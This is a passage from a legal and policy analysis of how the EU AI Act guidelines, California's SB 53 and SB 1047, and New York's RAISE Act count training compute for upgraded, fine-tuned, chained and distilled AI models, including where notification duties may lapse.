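Suppose a provider released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. In March 2026 it adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new name. Under the guidelines this is still the June 2025 model, so the provider appears to have another 17 months, until August 2027, to comply. A competitor that starts pre-training a new model in March 2026 and uses the same total compute, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, must notify the Commission before the run starts and meet every duty at release.

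A similar delay could apply to a model that crosses the threshold during the transition. If the provider of a model from early 2025 trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP adds another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 2026, the ordinary rule requires notice within two weeks, but the transition rule, read broadly, gives the provider until August 2027.

The sentence about the entire lifecycle can also be read more narrowly, as requiring that by August 2027 providers' compliance cover the model's whole history, including training before the Act applied. The guidelines go on to say that providers need not retrain old models or make them unlearn data to correct past actions where this is impossible, which fits that reading. It would leave open how far the extra time applies to later upgrades.

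In its FAQ, the European Commission (2025) explains that the Act applies to most high-risk systems that predate its high-risk rules only if someone significantly modifies them. For older general-purpose models, it gives only the 2027 date. The provider of an older model could argue that legislators deliberately chose not to let a modification end the special treatment of general-purpose models, since they did so for high-risk systems.

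A regulator has two replies. One of the Act's recitals states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", without limiting this to changes by other companies. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a product may also count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission cites both passages when it discusses outside companies that modify a model. If they were applied to the original provider, a model given 4 × 10^25 FLOP of additional training would look very much like a new product. But if the Commission tried to fine the provider, the provider would cite the Commission's own guidelines in its defence.

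The Commission's description of the large pre-training run as the foundational one leaves further room for interpretation. A provider that takes an early-2025 model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it on new, general data with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP could call this later development of the old model. But the new stage is six times the size of the original and serves the same purpose, so it also fits the description of a foundational run. Although calling it development would not reduce the compute count, it could bring the resulting model within the transition period. This is the easiest way for a developer to use the lifecycle rule to its advantage. As of October 2026, about ten months of the transition period remain.

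### The version the Commission gave up

The European Commission had considered a rule that would have caught most of these upgrades. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) already placed the start of the lifecycle at the large pre-training run. But a provider's own changes could still produce a "distinct model" if they used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant tier. For the lower tier, whose threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, the cutoff was about 3 × 10^21. For systemic-risk models it was about 3 × 10^24, and training above that level created a presumption that the systemic risk had changed significantly.

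The two tiers had separate tests, so the same upgrade could count as a distinct model for some duties and only as a new version for others. The table shows the results for a model originally trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Later training by the provider | Working paper, ordinary duties | Working paper, systemic-risk duties | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Same model | Same model | Same model |
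| 10^24 FLOP | Distinct model | Same model | Same model |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Distinct model | Distinct model | Same model |

Under the working paper, the March 2026 upgrade would have counted as a model that entered the market after August 2025, so the older provider would have lost its extra time. The provider would also have needed separate documentation and a separate risk assessment. The final text no longer includes this approach.

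The earlier rule had two serious faults, though. For this model, 3 × 10^21 FLOP is 0.015% of the original training, so almost any routine update would have required a new set of documents. A fixed threshold also encourages providers to split up their training. A provider could have added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in each of three upgrades, and the working paper did not explain whether the three would be counted together. The Commission has not given its reasons for the change, but either fault would be enough to justify it.

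Lawyers disagree on how complete the change is. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the final rule as "never a new model" when the original provider does the further training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, advises providers as well as outside companies to consider whether a significant change has created a new model. Orrick's reading is closer to the text of the rule, but the blog's caution has a practical basis, because its lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune openly available models with far less than a third of the original compute and quickly change what those models could do.

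### New and "substantially modified" models in California

Under SB 53, whether a model counts as new matters mainly for the transparency report. A frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a duty that the National Law Review lists among those already in effect. A developer that calls a major upgrade a version of an existing model can therefore avoid the report only by treating the changes as less than substantial, and the law does not define "substantially".

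SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published frontier AI framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Suppose a company counts an upgrade as substantial if it uses more than 10% of the model's earlier training compute. It then adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 2 × 10^26, and the model becomes much better at finding security flaws in software. The upgrade used only 5% of the earlier compute, so the company's rule doesn't require a new report. A rule based on test results for dangerous abilities would require one for the same upgrade.

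This freedom is limited because a large developer must comply with its own framework and publish a justification for any material change to it. A company that loosened its rule just before a release would therefore leave a public record. The state's Attorney General could also argue that the word "substantially" in the statute sets its own standard, regardless of the framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

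Smaller frontier developers need no framework, so they do not have to publish any criterion. An official definition of "substantially modified" is also unlikely soon. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules about the law's key definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations. Those cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

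The wording of SB 53 is also awkward for a model that becomes a frontier model through an upgrade. Suppose a developer has spent a year selling a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then trains it with another 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The developer could claim that the upgraded model is not new, because customers have used it for a year, and is not a modified version of an existing frontier model, because the earlier version was below the threshold, so neither half of the trigger applies. The sensible answer is that the model is a new frontier model on the day it first becomes one, but the wording does not settle this, so a court would have to.

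## Modification by another developer and the one-third rule

Many companies take a large model that somebody else has trained, often an open model whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further on their own data. The European Commission calls these companies downstream modifiers. The European lifecycle rule covers only later training by the original provider or on its behalf, so the Commission needed a separate test for downstream modifiers.

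The AI Act's recitals mention that companies may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

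For an ordinary model, the modifier's duties are narrower than the original provider's. Its documentation needs to describe only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must also file a notice, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

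### Why the Commission chose a ratio

The Commission expects a modification on this scale to change a model enough that regulators and business customers need new information about it. It also expects the modifier to have used enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of such large changes when assessing risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

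The one-third rule uses a ratio because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 for one with 100 billion. A fixed limit of 10^23 would catch only the larger model, although both modifiers used the same data. If the original developers had trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, each modifier would have used one-fifteenth of the original compute, and both would fall below the one-third threshold.

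For ordinary fine-tuning of all a model's parameters, the one-third rule therefore compares amounts of training data. A modifier becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The rule is fair between large and small models, but it favors modifiers of models trained on more data. For example, one of the two anonymous models from the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier can add 1.1 trillion before becoming a provider. The other has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier can add 12 trillion.

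### Fine-tuning on the original provider's machines

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through an online interface without holding the weights. Either the provider or the customer could count as the modifier, and here too control over the weights may be an important factor. According to CADE, operational control over the resulting system is also a factor in the AI Office's later questions and answers.

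Who made the change matters most for a model close to 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a provider trained a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a customer's fine-tuning job takes another 2 × 10^23. If the customer made the change, it used about 2% of the original compute and nobody has a new duty. If the provider made it, the total under the lifecycle rule is 1.01 × 10^25 and the provider must notify.

A provider in this position would prefer to call its customers the modifiers. The provider's control of the weights is evidence against this, but the customer chose the data and the purpose, and the training was not done for the provider's benefit. With an open model, there is no such doubt about who the modifier is, because whoever downloads a copy controls it.

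### Passing 10^25 with no clear duty to notify

Suppose company A releases an open model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B, which has no connection with A, downloads it, adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training and sells the result in Europe. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. If A had done all the training, it would have to notify the Commission. But B used 32% of the original compute, just under the one-third limit of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the indicative test it is not a provider, and only providers must notify.

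A is not an obvious candidate either, because its own model is still at 9.0 × 10^24 and it may not know that B exists. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for changes too small to create a new model. The firm infers that the original provider is still responsible. This inference is hard to apply to systemic risk, because A cannot report compute it did not use or test a model it does not have.

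The Commission would have a better case against B. The one-third figure is only an indication of whether a change is significant for capabilities or systemic risk, and B's change took the model from below the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities to above it. B also developed a model and sold it under its own name, which fits the Act's general definition of a provider. Under the rule on pre-existing weights, B's model has a total of 1.19 × 10^25.

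B would respond by citing the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission might persuade a court that B should notify from now on, but it would struggle to justify fining B for relying on a figure the Commission itself published. Under the current guidelines, nobody has a clear duty to notify about this model.

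The gap is narrow for a single modification. The original model has to be between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, because adding a third to anything smaller does not reach the threshold. The modified model cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25. If B had used 3.1 × 10^24 instead, it would be the provider of a model totalling 1.21 × 10^25 and would have to notify.

B could try to widen the gap by using the narrow count, which covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose A's model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP on this count, and B adds reinforcement learning that uses 9 × 10^23 for updates and 3 × 10^24 for generating attempts at the tasks. B could claim to have used 11% of the original compute. If the attempts count, B used 49% and is a provider. The Commission has a good reply, since the wide count applies when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and the modified model's total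 of 1.19 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the guidelines do not specify which count applies to a modification that takes a model across the threshold.

### Chains of modifications

Companies can also modify a model that others have already modified. Suppose an open model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Several independent companies in turn each download the latest version, add just under a third of the compute used so far, and publish the result. Each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so the model passes 10^25 at the fifth step. After eight steps the total is about 3 × 10^25, ten times the original.

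This works only if "the original model" means the version that each company downloaded. The guidelines do not define the phrase, which could also mean the model at the start of the chain. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the Commission looks at each company's addition separately or at everything added since the start.

| Meaning of "original model" | Compute compared with one-third of it | Largest total after eight steps with no new provider |
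|---|---|---|
| The version the company downloaded | The company's own addition | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The model at the start of the chain | The company's own addition | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The model at the start of the chain | All additions so far | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

The wording suggests that the reference point is the model at the start of the chain. The guidelines contrast modifiers with the "original provider", and a company whose change is too small does not become a provider, so the first model is still the only one in the chain with a provider. If a later company exceeds the limit, it becomes the provider of its own version, which could sensibly serve as the new reference point.

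The purpose of the test gives some support to using the downloaded version as the baseline, since the Commission wants to know how much one company changed a model, and that company may not know what others did before it. Adding up every company's changes would also be harsh on the last one, which could become a provider by adding a tiny amount. Comparing each company's addition with the original model is a reasonable compromise. Total compute can still pass 10^25, but it grows by a fixed amount at each step instead of multiplying.

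A single company might also do all eight steps itself. The guidelines do not specify whether its rounds of training are counted together, but they should be, because the company knows about every round. If it divided the work only to keep each round under the one-third threshold, or gave each round to a different subsidiary, EU courts would have good grounds to call the arrangement artificial.

It would also gain little apart from avoiding the notice. The eight steps together take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 15 million hours on H100 chips at half their peak speed, which would cost $30 million at $2 per hour. With about a tenth more compute, the same company could train a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model from scratch. Independent companies could form a chain without planning to, but the eighth would have to spend about $8 million on its step.

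### When the modifier does not know the original compute

To apply the one-third rule, a modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model. The European Commission lists computational resources among the details that providers must document for the authorities. Its list of what they must give downstream companies includes the model's architecture and parameters but not its training compute, so a modifier may have to estimate the figure. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

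| Compute of the original model | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if it cannot know or estimate it | Second limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 17% |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 11% |

A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has no duties as a provider if it knows the original figure, because it has used only 5% of that amount. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the same modification exceeds the fallback limit by half. The company then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The original provider can therefore decide whether its customers have these duties by publishing or withholding the training compute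 figure.

For any original model above the relevant threshold, the fallback limit is lower than the true one, so a modifier has a strong incentive to estimate the original's training compute and to estimate high. The company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP has no provider duties if it can defend an estimate of at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the original. If the model is dense, the company can multiply the published number of parameters by six and by a guess at the number of training tokens. The Commission expects such estimates to be accurate to within 30% in the modifier's best judgement, but a modifier has much less information than the company that trained the model.

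A modifier also needs to know which fallback figure applies. If the original provider has not disclosed whether its model poses systemic risk, the modifier has to choose between two limits that differ by a factor of 100.

### Fixed amounts and lower percentages

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, used a fixed amount of compute for modifications to models already above 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, a fine-tuned copy could have been a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The European guidelines leave that question open. Before training its own model, the original developer would have needed a written safety protocol that set out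 how to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and described how the tests would deal with later modifications.

It did not do so for all copies. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million, which pays for about 9 × 10^24 operations at $2 per H100-hour. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an unmodified copy was a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, since it left out the copies most people could afford to make.

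For a model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 is close to the European limit of 3.3 × 10^25. The gap widens for larger models because SB 1047's limit is fixed. At 10^27 operations, it is only 3% of the original compute, so a modifier would become a developer after training on far less new data than under the European rule. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the limit from 2027, and updates would have been necessary to avoid covering routine fine-tuning.

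Pistillo and Villalobos proposed their 15% line for a different purpose, to decide when fine-tuning compute should count towards a threshold at all. They used a measured relationship in which a model's prediction error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of −0.15. The 2% reduction in error they looked for therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute.

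By the same formula, the European rule's one-third increase in compute reduces the error by about 4%, roughly twice the smallest change that Pistillo and Villalobos considered detectable. Ten times the compute, as in the eight-step chain, reduces it by about 29%. But the formula describes general training on broad data. A company that fine-tunes a model for programming can improve the model's programming far more than its general prediction error would suggest.

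The table applies the tests to a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, assuming compute at $2 per H100-hour.

| Added by another company | EU, original compute known | EU, fallback | SB 1047 | 15% proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 (4%) | Not a provider | Provider | Neither covered model nor derivative | Not counted |
| 2.5 × 10^25 (21%) | Not a provider | Provider | Derivative | Counted |
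| 3.5 × 10^25 (29%) | Not a provider | Provider | New covered model | Counted |
| 4.5 × 10^25 (38%) | Provider | Provider | New covered model | Counted |

### Fine-tuning an open model under SB 53

SB 53, California's current law, has no special rule for developers who modify someone else's model, so their duties depend on the definition of a frontier developer. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model because the count includes the original training run. But whether the company is a frontier developer depends on the computing power it has used or intends to use. It used about 1% of the required amount, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer and does not have to publish a transparency report.

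The Attorney General could argue that the compute used for the company's model includes the original training run, no matter who performed it. Under that reading, a student who fine-tunes a large open model over a weekend and posts the result online would be a frontier developer. A legislature that wanted to spare smaller companies probably did not intend this.

The natural reading leaves a wider gap than the European rule does. If one company trains an open model with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. The modifier could add as much as 9.9 × 10^25, more than the original training, and still not be a frontier developer. New York's wording about a "group of persons acting in concert" would help a regulator there only if the two companies had coordinated.

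### Whether small modifications should count

The practical reason to exempt small modifiers is that there are so many of them. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. By contrast, Epoch AI counted at least 201 models of any kind trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If every modifier counted as a provider, the AI Office would spend most of its time on companies that had barely changed a model.

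One reply is that the obligations of general-purpose model providers are manageable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says. This is a fair argument for a lower limit on ordinary models, where a modifier only has to document its changes. It is much weaker for models with systemic risk, because a small firm adapting an open model for customer service would have to run safety evaluations meant for the largest developers.

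The main argument for counting small changes is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Reasoning training, the clearest recent example, makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that it took a fifth as much compute as pre-training for R1-Zero and under a tenth as much for o1, so a company that did the same to another developer's base model would stay under the one-third limit. The 15% proposal would count R1-Zero's reasoning training but not o1's. The estimates are rough, but the true figures would have to be much higher to reach a third.

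A modification can also make a model riskier without making it more capable. Removing safeguards against dangerous misuse, which SB 1047 counted as a post-training modification, can take very little training. Orrick also points out that fine-tuning a model on new data can give it different biases and risks.

Who should deal with these risks depends on the original model. The European Commission argues that developers who make large modifications should be responsible because the original provider cannot foresee changes of that size, which implies that it can foresee smaller ones. The provider of a model above 10^25 should therefore cover in its risk assessment what others could do with a little fine-tuning, including removing the safeguards. A provider below 10^25 has no duty to assess systemic risk, so when another developer pushes the model over the threshold with less than a third more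 compute, perhaps neither company will have examined that risk.

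## Distillation and training on another model's outputs

A company can also build on an existing model without changing its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Developers also distil their own flagship models into smaller, cheaper versions. MultiState's policy summary *The RAISE Act* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples.

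### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model that reads "The capital of Australia is" learns only that the next token in this passage was "Canberra". A teacher model given the same words assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". In the classic form of distillation, the developer trains the student model to reproduce these probabilities, so the student learns more from each token than it would from raw text.

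A developer normally needs to run the teacher directly to see all its probabilities. A developer who rents online access mostly gets text, but can ask the teacher for answers, explanations and worked solutions and train the student on these as if they were ordinary text.

The student needs less compute partly because it is usually smaller, so training on each token takes fewer operations. It also trains on working solutions the teacher has already found, whereas a model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning may throw away nine attempts out of ten.

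Suppose a developer trained a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation, that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher generated one trillion of those tokens, that took another 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the teacher's.

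### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos's upper estimate of a tenfold saving covers distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier agent to train its successor faster. The estimate combines results that measure different things.

| Model or technique | What the experiment compared | Saving |
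|---|---|---|
| MiniLLM | Compute for distilled and ordinary models to reach the same performance | 60% |
| Kickstarting | Training steps needed to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6 times fewer |
| Reincarnation | Compute needed to match the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times less |
| Reincarnation | Compute needed to surpass the earlier agent | 2 to 5 times less |
| Orca, taught by GPT-4 and ChatGPT | Compute, compared with ChatGPT | 10 times less |
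| MiniMA, taught by a Llama 2 model | Compute, compared with its teacher | 50 times less |
| TinyBERT | Size, compared with its teacher | 7.5 times smaller |
| DistilBERT | Size, compared with its teacher | 40% smaller |

The size comparisons are weak evidence about compute, because a small model trained on many tokens can take more compute than a larger one. The figures for Orca and MiniMA show how little compute the students took, but not that they performed as well as their teachers. Kickstarting and reincarnation concern agents that learn by trial and error, which is a different task from learning language. Only MiniLLM directly compares language models of equal performance, and it shows a saving of a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure savings. The experiments also date from 2024 or earlier, before developers relied heavily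 on reasoning training, so the figure for today's models could be quite different.

Even at the low figure, a 60% saving in compute, the student's 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training is equivalent to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, which is above the EU threshold. At a tenfold saving it would be equivalent to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute used to train the teacher. A student that mainly imitates its teacher is unlikely to get that far ahead of it.

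### The teacher and student under each law

The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The student's total is therefore 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer does not have to file a notice. The student is still far above 10^23 FLOP, so the ordinary duties for general-purpose models apply. The table also shows the result with every figure multiplied by ten, because the state thresholds are ten times higher.

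| Law | Teacher 3 × 10^25, student 7 × 10^24 | Teacher 3 × 10^26, student 7 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice for the teacher only | Notice for both |
| California SB 53 | Neither is a frontier model | Only the teacher is a frontier model |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | Neither is a frontier model | Both are frontier models if their abilities are similar |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Neither is a frontier model | Only the teacher is a frontier model |

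In Europe, whether the developer must notify the Commission depends on how it distils. Getting the teacher's probabilities for all 10 trillion training tokens would take 10^25 FLOP, because the teacher would have to process every token. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model but not the compute used to run it, so under the general rule the student's total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to notify. If the teacher instead writes one trillion tokens of text, the total stays below the threshold.

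When an outside developer rents the teacher, the result can depend on its guess about the teacher's size. Suppose the developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train its student and buys one trillion tokens from the teacher. The total is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP if it guesses that the teacher has 200 billion parameters, and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it guesses one trillion.

If the teacher's owner posts the trillion tokens online, the compute used to produce them no longer counts toward the first student's total, which falls to 6 × 10^24. Fifty other developers can then train on the same text without counting that compute either.

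### When one company trains both models

The guidelines' rule that a provider's later work continues the same model could change the European result. The Commission introduces that rule by naming distillation, merging and quantisation (storing parameters with fewer digits) as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the student counts as a later stage of the teacher, it belongs to a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider has all the duties for systemic risk.

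The example student is probably a separate model, because a model's lifecycle starts at its large pre-training run and this student had its own run on 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The exclusion for parent models also applies when the same company makes both the parent and the student.

That exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission always counts compute that directly updates a model's own parameters, so a developer could not use this wording to exclude the teacher's training by arguing that teacher and student are one model under the lifecycle rule. If that argument worked, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 7 × 10^24 because its developer had distilled it.

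The answer is less clear for a much smaller student. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens written by the teacher takes only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The student has no pre-training on ordinary text, so the only large pre-training run in its history is the teacher's. Its developer could argue that the small run on the teacher's tokens gave the student its general abilities. If that argument fails, the weaker student inherits the teacher's duties while the stronger one does not.

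If the developer makes the student by cutting down the teacher's network and retraining what remains, the student contains the teacher's weights. The Commission's rule on pre-existing weights then adds 3 × 10^25 to the student's total.

A provider whose teacher was on the market before August 2025 might prefer the reading that treats teacher and student as one model, since the student would then have until August 2027 to comply. The provider could not then claim that the student is a separate model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The rules for internal use determine whether a developer must declare a teacher that it never releases.

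The lifecycle rule does not cover an independent company that trains on the teacher's outputs. The one-third rule does not cover it either, because that rule applies to companies that modify a model, and this company has not changed the teacher. The student is the company's own model, with a total of 7 × 10^24.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature is the only one of the three that tried to cover student models directly. The bill it passed in June 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. Paragraph (a) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. Paragraph (b) covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a paragraph (a) model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no equivalent, as DLA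 Piper (2025) points out.

The $5 million minimum cost for distilled models was missing from an earlier print of the bill, S. 6953-A, in which the New York State Senate put that figure in the definition of a large developer. A company that already counted as large would have had duties for every distilled model it deployed, however small. Cooley still describes the $5 million as part of the test for large developers, but the 2026 amendment repeals the text of S. 6953-B, which has the figure in the distillation clause.

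At $2 per H100-hour and half of peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The revised bill also counted only the cost of the "final training run", while the earlier version had counted all compute used in training. This and other wording left developers room to avoid the threshold.

| Condition in the clause | A student that could fall outside it |
|---|---|
| The developer uses a supervised learning technique | One that learns by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its answers |
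| The student is smaller than the teacher | One with as many parameters as the teacher |
| Its capabilities are similar or equivalent | One that is weaker overall but just as good at finding security flaws |
| The teacher is a paragraph (a) model | One distilled from another student |
| The final training run costs more than $5 million | One with expensive pre-training followed by a short, cheap run on the teacher's outputs |

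The clause also did little about companies that distilled another developer's model. Freelance journalist Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that legislators had included it so that the law would still apply to a company like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way. But a company whose only frontier model was a $67 million student, like the larger one in the table above, would have had no duties because it would have fallen short of the bill's $100 million spending test for large developers. To reach $100 million with a single student, it would have needed about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly the ordinary threshold. The teacher also had to exceed 10^26 operations, which no known model did at the end of 2024. The clause would have worked much better against a company that distilled its own flagship, because the flagship alone would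 have made it a large developer.

Shortly before her December deadline, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's text, according to Lapowsky's two anonymous sources. One said of the missing distillation provisions, "They just let China off the hook." The governor's spokesperson would not discuss the details. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature.

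The reason she gave in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". That could describe the distillation clause, which included no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities", but it could equally describe much of the rest of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a provision on a related worry, which would let a developer explain the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident involving a model changed by an unaffiliated company.

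Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the original bill, the distillation clause would have taken effect on 19 March, eight days before the signing.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes its method of counting compute from California law. A regulator could argue that distillation counts as modifying a preceding model, which would add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. This argument would probably fail, since distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. From January 2028, however, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year and may recommend changes to the law, including a new distillation clause.

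### Should the teacher's compute count?

The teacher's training contributed to the student's capabilities, so without the exclusion it would count under the Commission's general rule. The exclusion looks stranger when compared with the treatment of weights. A developer that starts from a copy of the teacher's weights must add 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while one that trains on a trillion of the teacher's tokens adds only the compute used to generate them, even though both models' capabilities come partly from the same earlier training run.

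One objection is double counting, since developers would report the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP twenty times if it had twenty students. This is less serious than it sounds because the threshold applies to each model separately and nobody adds the reports together. The Commission already accepts the same repetition when several models start from one checkpoint.

A bigger problem with simply adding the teacher's compute to the student's is that the total doesn't reflect how much the student learned. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 170 billion of the teacher's tokens takes about 10^21 FLOP. Adding the teacher's compute would raise the model's total to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer would have to assess systemic risk for a model that can run on a phone.

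Pistillo and Villalobos propose two other rules. One would apply the duties to any student whose teacher is above the threshold. The other would make the threshold for students ten times lower, which is 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The table applies both rules, and a European version of New York's clause, to three students.

| Rule | 10^21 student, 3 × 10^25 teacher | 7 × 10^24 student, 3 × 10^25 teacher | 7 × 10^24 student, 9 × 10^24 teacher |
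|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the teacher out (current EU rule) | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Add the teacher's compute | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Lower the threshold for students to 10^24 | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Teacher above the threshold, and student's final run above $5 million | No notice | Notice | No notice |

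With a lower threshold, the student's developer does not need to know how much compute the teacher took. But the lower threshold relies on an estimated tenfold saving. With MiniLLM's saving of 60%, the equivalent threshold would be 4 × 10^24, close to what New York's $5 million buys. A cost floor combined with a test of the teacher gives the most sensible results in the table, provided that the developer can find out the teacher's compute, which it usually cannot do for a rented model.

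Any of these rules would also need to define a student. Most text collections from the web now include some text written by chatbots that nobody can identify. If training on a single generated page were enough to make a model a student, nearly every new language model would be one. Legislators would need to set a minimum share of training data that comes from a teacher, or a test of whether the developer chose the teacher's outputs deliberately.

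The burden on smaller organisations depends on the rule. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24, so lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have added about 20 at most. They concede that the number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap. For example, a team of six used it to develop Orca.

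The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act on behalf of open-source AI, said the bill would require the developer of an open model to assess the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from it, and called this "clearly an impossibility". The bill's wording was narrower. It required a procedure for testing whether a frontier model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer can test that once, on its own model, though it would have to guess what a determined outsider might achieve.

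### Training on another company's outputs without permission

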